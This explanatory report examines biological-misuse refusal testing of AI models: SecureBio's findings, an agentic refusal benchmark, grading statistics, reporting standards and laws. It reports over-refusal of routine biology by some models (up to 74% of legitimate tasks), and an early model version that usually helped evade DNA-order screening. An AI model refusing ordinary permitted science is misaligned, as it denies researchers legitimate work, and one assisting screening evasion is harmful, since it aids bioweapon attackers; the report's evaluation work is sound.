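Opus 5.5 had a very low permit score in October, when it declined about 90 of the 144 benign prompts. Only 60 of those prompts are borderline, so at least 30 of the refusals must have been on everyday biology. A week later it declined about 62, and nearly all of those could have been borderline cases. In the July paper, the lowest permit score was 76.3%, and SecureBio described over-refusal as a problem for a minority of models. It still affected only a minority in November, but the worst case was far worse than in July.

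SecureBio traced the change to Anthropic's API-level blocks and linked it to the Fable 5.2 card's statement that Anthropic has kept reducing false alarms. Because Opus 5.5 has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, people using Anthropic's apps may have received a fallback answer where SecureBio recorded a refusal.

Grok 4.7's decline also came from its system-level blocks. The number of restricted prompts it answered rose from about 46 to about 80 in a month.

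A score published at launch may therefore describe safeguards that no longer exist. This may also affect the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave Sol's refuse score as 66%, and OpenAI's September card appears to repeat that result. If Sol's safeguards changed over the summer as much as GPT-5.5's did in the spring, the real gap between the two models in September could have been much wider or narrower than 17 points.

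### The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra

Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. One of SecureBio's tests, Advanced Screening Evasion, measures whether an AI agent can get round that screening. Although it is a capability test, SecureBio also records how often a model refuses to take part.

SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the model's release. The versions had the same underlying model but different safeguards. One had the biological classifiers switched off, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. In this version, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests, while the earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested this way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them.

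In some of the other 97.9% of cases, the model helped only after replacing the high-risk sequence with a harmless one. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the direct risk, but warns that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The results for each version were:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
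|---|---|
| Early version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | 100% |
| Version with no biological safeguards | 0% |

SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

The versions with production safeguards refused every request throughout testing, because the system blocked the requests before the model's own refusals mattered. An ordinary user would therefore have been unlikely to get this help even if OpenAI had released the early version. The people most likely to get it would have been attackers who had bypassed the classifiers, and approved users for whom OpenAI had relaxed them. For both groups, the model's own refusals may be the main remaining barrier. The model was also capable of doing harm, since the version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the test,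 slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

This account of the fault comes from SecureBio. The fault may share a cause with the weaker jailbreak resistance that OpenAI reports in its GPT-6.2 card, but the two failures are different. A model that reliably refuses dangerous tasks can still be jailbroken, whereas the early GPT-6.2 Astra usually failed to refuse in a test that was not designed as a jailbreak.

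The rise from 2.1% to 100% is also weaker evidence of a repair than it seems. OpenAI knew which task the model had failed, and SecureBio used the same task to check the new version. SecureBio forbids developers from training on its tests, but OpenAI could still have strengthened refusals for this kind of request without correcting whatever had weakened them. An agent task that SecureBio had not mentioned in its preliminary findings would have been a better check.

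### A second outside test, for agents

BioTIER consists of chat questions, but scientists increasingly give models whole tasks, with data files and software tools. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well refusals work in that setting. The benchmark comes from LatchBio and American Wetware, and Grok 4.6 later did unusually well on it.

Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks. Sixty-one are "routine" analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are "red-team" tasks that look like ordinary research but hide a hazard, usually in an attached file, so the model has to examine the data to discover what it is working on. Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools.

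The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, which were legitimate, and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), so the stricter combinations were mostly more cautious about everything rather than better at recognising danger.

The test records separately whether a filter blocked a request or the model declined it. In one harness, GPT-5.5's filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks that reached it. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which are common in the routine tasks.

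That conclusion is plausible, but the test's design makes the result look worse. The specialists kept obvious warning words out of the red-team tasks and chose routine tasks in which such words often appear, so a filter that relied on vocabulary was almost bound to do badly. The finding is still worrying, because a competent attacker would avoid those words too, but it doesn't show that filters block more science than misuse in ordinary traffic.

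Wintermute and colleagues also asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they were given the task itself. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few were left to compare.

The results for Grok 4.6, which relied mainly on its own refusals, are better evidence that a model can separate the two kinds of task. LatchBio found that the model was good at noticing attempts to conceal a threat. SpaceXAI explains that LatchBio combines the two results with a harmonic mean, which gives zero to any model that refuses everything or refuses nothing, so a model can't score well through caution alone.

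LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* states that the benchmark could not isolate the classifiers from a provider's other system-level safeguards. The results therefore show that something outside the model stopped a request, but not which part of the system did.

### Where should the line lie?

The two benchmarks differ on what counts as a good score. Under SecureBio's standard, an ideal model refuses all 398 restricted prompts from the general public and answers all 144 others. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single pattern of refusals is correct. They think a consumer chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should behave differently, and that a model need not always accept even their benchmark's routine tasks. Some of those tasks involve the kind of published dual-use research that SecureBio would keep from the general public, so the same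 behaviour could lower a model's score on one test and raise it on the other.

Many biologists would prefer looser restrictions. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says that when he uses frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle helped create the benchmark and works in the field, so he has an interest in looser restrictions, but the refusal rates of up to 74% on routine tasks support his complaint.

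SecureBio argues for a common refusal standard because attackers can exploit any difference between models. If every capable model refused the same questions, attackers would gain nothing by switching between them. However, SecureBio acknowledges that a shared standard can have shared blind spots. An agreement among the large companies also wouldn't bind the developers of open-weight models.

People who accept SecureBio's tiers may still disagree with combining them into one score. A model that refused all 249 of the highest-risk prompts and answered all 149 dual-use prompts would have a refuse score of 62.6%. A model that refused all the dual-use prompts but only 150 of the highest-risk ones would score 75.1%, although it would be far more dangerous. Reporting the tiers separately would solve this problem and let readers who favour more open access for researchers focus on the highest-risk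 score.

When SecureBio analysed refusals across all 52 models, the largest difference was in how often they refused. The second largest was in the kind of question they refused. Anthropic's models were more likely to decline conceptual questions, while recent models from OpenAI and Google mainly declined practical ones. OpenAI's approach probably keeps a model more useful for teaching. But after testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio warned that high-level guidance could still help experienced people, who may need a research direction more than instructions.

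SecureBio admits that its specialists had to make subjective judgements about risk. It also required reviewers to agree on each prompt, which probably excluded some of the most disputed questions. Developers' real policies may therefore differ even more than their BioTIER scores do.

### What SecureBio needs from developers

Anyone with access to a released model can test it. SecureBio compared 52 released models this way and noticed the changes in Grok and Claude. Testers need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release or with its classifiers off, and the developer decides how long they have and which versions they receive.

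Whether a model is tested with its filters on can determine what the test shows. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April, with the biological filters off. The model refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's score included its filters, so SecureBio could not say which would be safer in use. SecureBio had versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without the classifiers, so it could tell whether a failure came from the model or the classifiers.

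SecureBio has published rules meant to protect its independence. It chooses its own methods and controls what it writes. Developers see a report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others, and it refuses funding that depends on the outcome. It also keeps some questions private so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on those developers have seen. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER, though SecureBio says funders had no part in its content or analysis.

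These rules are sensible, but outsiders have to trust SecureBio to follow them, and SecureBio helped write the industry standard they are based on. SecureBio also depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to offer access next time. SecureBio's account of GPT-5.6 Sol ends by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and looking forward to more work with AI companies, which is ordinary courtesy but also reflects this dependence.

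The GPT-6.2 report is good evidence that this dependence has not silenced SecureBio, since it describes a serious fault in the flagship model of a company whose cooperation SecureBio needs. However, SecureBio published the report on December 2, after OpenAI had corrected the fault and released the model. Reporting a fault that a developer had declined to fix before launch would be a harder test of SecureBio's independence.

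## What a card must disclose for two scores to be compared

SecureBio published its prompt counts, policy and grading rules, so readers can work out much of why its refusal score for GPT-6 Astra was 17 points below OpenAI's. OpenAI published less about its own test, so readers have to guess at some of how that test contributed to the gap. The table lists the facts a reader needs alongside a refusal score and what OpenAI reports on each for GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals.

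| Fact | How it can change the score | What OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | Prompts saved from earlier failures are harder than fresh ones | Three kinds of source |
| Prompt count | A small set gives a less certain score | Nothing |
| Policy boundary | One policy can pass an answer that another fails | The ordinary boundary, without definitions of the prompt labels |
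| Model version | Developers update models without renaming them | The name, but not the reasoning effort |
| Active layers | A classifier may block what the model would answer | The model without its monitors |
| Attempts allowed | A model that withstands one attempt may fail within 100 | Nothing |
| Grader and its error rate | A strict grader fails more answers than a lenient one | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | A small change may be due to chance | Nothing |

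Some of these omissions matter less when a developer runs two models through the same test. An unusually strict grader, for example, lowers both scores, so the difference between them is still informative. That doesn't help a reader compare OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's, or a new card with an old one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise says that policymakers and regulators need clear and consistent reports to compare systems.

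### Sampling error

A refusal score is an estimate from a sample of prompts. If a model scores *p* on *n* independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The next table applies this formula to 0.943, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on severe prompts.

| Prompts | Margin on one score of 0.943 | Margin on the gap between two such scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 6.4 points |
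| 500 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

With 500 prompts, Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92.3% to 96.3%, and with 100 it could be below 90%. The margin of error on the difference between two scores is wider because both scores are uncertain. A developer needs four times as many prompts to halve either margin.

The formula is unreliable for scores close to 100%. One failure in 500 gives a score of 99.8% with a margin of 0.4 percentage points, so the top of the range would be above 100%. A more exact method gives a range from about 98.9% to just under 100%. Violation rates of zero, like those xAI reported for Grok, also need the more exact method.

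Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a developer runs 100 prompts five times each and reports 500 responses. If the correlation between runs is 0.8, meaning a model that fails a prompt once usually fails it again, those responses carry about as much information as 119 separate prompts, which raises the margin of error from 2.0 to 4.2 points. A card therefore needs to give both the number of prompts and the number of runs.

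OpenAI does use statistical tests elsewhere. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the new answers automatically. It forecast, for instance, that about 8.6 per 100,000 Sol turns would break the harassment policy. Only two changes from GPT-5.5 were statistically significant: a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in poor mental-health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, and the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

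Researchers would learn much more about everyday use from a forecast like this for biology than from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But the forecasts would have to stay comparable from one card to the next. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check the forecasts in that model's card against what had happened.

### Grader error

A larger test reduces sampling error but not grader error. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts. A lenient grader that catches 80% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones would report an unsafe rate of 2.6%. A strict grader that catches 95% and wrongly flags 4% would report 5.8%. The same model would therefore score 97.4% or 94.2% on safe completion, depending on the grader.

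Readers can correct for the grader's mistakes if the developer publishes both error rates. The true unsafe rate is the reported rate minus the false-flag rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. With the invented error rates used here, GPT-5.6 Sol's reported 5.7% would mean a true rate of about 5.9% under the lenient grader and 1.9% under the strict one. That gap is wider than the difference between most of the models in OpenAI's table.

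The correction assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on every model, which may not be true. If one model's polite refusals contain usable detail, a grader that scores plain answers well could miss it. Ideally, developers would check the grader against human experts on each new model's responses.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reporting standard for biology, but it covers only capability tests. It contains 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover many of the facts in the first table. Under STREAM, a developer should report the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty. If a model graded the answers,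 the developer should also say whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other graders.

Other criteria concern how a developer interprets the results. It should state in advance what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It should also report how long its staff had to study the results before release and whether they had any notable disagreements.

STREAM excludes red-teaming and human trials. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. Most of it would also suit refusal tests, with additions for the policy boundary, the attacker's budget and the benign prompts that reveal over-refusal. Even then it would rate only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly documenting a very easy test.

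*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. A report combining the best practice of all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23.

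None of the three cards met the other seven requirements. They gave no example questions, no full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and no description of a specific result that would have proved their conclusions wrong.

One of the omissions Reed and colleagues found hid a real change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not how the easier format might affect the result. However, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

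The three assessors who marked the reports had all helped to write STREAM, and they admit that applying it took judgement, although they invited the companies to challenge their findings. The reports came out before the standard did, so low marks don't mean that anyone ignored it. But Reed and colleagues picked reports that were unusually detailed for their time, and other developers' reports would probably have scored lower.

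GPT-6 Astra's refusal table would do badly on the criteria that carry over, with credit for little beyond stating which safeguards were active.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

STREAM sets out what to report, but developers also need to decide who may see it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the information from biological safety tests among three audiences. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the tiers reflect discussions among its members.

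| Tier | Audience | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, main findings, limitations, a suitably redacted example question |
| 2 | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation |
| 3 | Those responsible for reducing the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

The Forum describes these tests as measures of biological knowledge and capability, and doesn't list refusal tests among them. But the first tier includes general risk levels before and after safeguards, and an overall refusal score would fit there. A prompt count would fit there too, since the Forum wants developers to discuss a study's statistical power among its limitations.

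The Frontier Model Forum's tiers have no rubric, so readers can't score a card against them as they can against STREAM. The Forum calls its guidelines general rather than absolute, and allows developers to move some information to a more private tier if the results are alarming. The Forum's publications list shows no revised version as of September 2026.

That flexibility makes comparisons less reliable. If developers publish good results and withhold bad ones, the average published score will be too high, and a missing score could mean either a bad result or no test. The Forum's brief reports that some experts want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which would partly address the problem. The same argument applies to a high refusal score, which developers also use to reassure the public.

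### AEF-1 and outside assessors

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside assessments of AI models, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on their independence, access and transparency. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM. AEF-1 can apply to a refusal test if an outsider runs it, and SecureBio reviewed its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against the standard. It doesn't apply to the refusal tests developers run themselves, so their cards have no AEF-1 marks.

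Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the assessor, and the assessor must disclose conflicts of interest. Assessors complete a checklist about these conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist leaves large gaps. It covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the assessment, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

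Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks about a job with the company, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody was working for both organizations. He seems to have learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. The example shows a weakness in the standard, but it isn't evidence that the conflict changed METR's findings.

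Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and can come to depend financially on the companies whose products they test. Disclosure helps readers judge that risk, but it doesn't pay the assessor's staff if a developer ends the relationship.

### What the law requires

No law discussed here appears to require a developer to publish a biological refusal score.

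| Rules | Timing | What the public gets | Refusal score required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties began in August 2025 | A summary of the risk assessment and safeguards, where needed | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A safety framework | No |
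| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar disclosures to those in California and New York | Apparently not |

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results, explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Officials may therefore get most of what they need to compare two scores.

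The public gets much less information. Developers publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. A one-sentence statement that the model reliably refused dangerous biology requests could meet this requirement.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how outsiders were involved, which they can do in a system card. If a developer relied on a refusal test, the test result might belong in the summary, but the law doesn't prescribe a measure, sample size or format. A developer may redact material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. It must then describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the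 unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes it riskier for them to publish a numerical pass mark. The law may therefore unintentionally encourage vague standards like the "margin of security" that replaced xAI's limit of 1 in 20.

New York's law will also require large developers to have frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports might show that a refusal system had failed, but only after the incident.

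Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could inspect the prompts, confirm the count and regrade a sample without making any of them public. Brundage (2026) lists corporate accounts among the things that get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do, and such an audit would slightly narrow that gap. But the audit may not cover the refusal score if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework and that framework contains no standard for refusals.

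### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to publish their test prompts. The most dangerous questions reveal what experts think an attacker needs to know, and a detailed scenario shows which steps are hardest. The Frontier Model Forum adds that publication can do harm just by drawing attention to a method of attack. Published prompts can also end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the test.

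Most of the facts needed to compare two scores contain no biology. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a test had 500 prompts, that its grader wrongly flagged 4% of safe answers, or that the pass mark was 99%. SecureBio has published the size of its benchmark, apparently without harm.

Whether to publish overall error rates is a slightly harder question. Attackers could infer from a 20% miss rate that a few more tries may work, though they could also find that out by trying. Rates for narrow topics are more dangerous because they could reveal a specific weakness, like the theme that SecureBio left unnamed. A sensible rule would be to publish overall rates and keep topic-level rates private until the developer has fixed the weakness. The Forum similarly suggests that developers could share vulnerabilities more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months.

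Participants in a discussion described by the AI Security Institute also saw a tension between openness about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities. They did not settle what to share.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show any details that must stay secret to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the card. An institute could confirm, for example, that the test had 500 prompts, that none came from the training data, and that experts agreed with the grader on 97% of a sample. This would answer most of the questions about OpenAI's refusal table without releasing any prompts. The arrangement would work only if the institute could also say publicly that the evidence was poor.

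### Private reports and redactions

Public cards summarize longer private documents, such as OpenAI's internal safeguards reports and Google's safety cases. These documents may contain the missing counts and error rates, but outsiders can't assume that they do, or that the full argument is stronger than the summary.

An outside reader with access to private material can reach a different conclusion from the developer. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, using some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, in METR's view, was that a staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Nobody has published a comparable review of OpenAI's biological safeguards report.

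Developers usually keep some control over what such a reader can publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not veto reports by METR's embedded staff but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

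Some redactions are necessary because a report on a biological safeguard might contain a working attack. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, allows redactions if they are temporary and protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information or critical intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is the widest. A developer could argue that its classifier's miss rate is commercially sensitive, although the rate would reveal very little about how the classifier works.

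Developers can also exert control well before there is a report to redact. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recognises that they may need confidentiality agreements and limits on copying, but warns that too much control over an assessor's notes and records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility. For example, if an assessor can't keep the graded responses, nobody outside the company can later check a disputed score.
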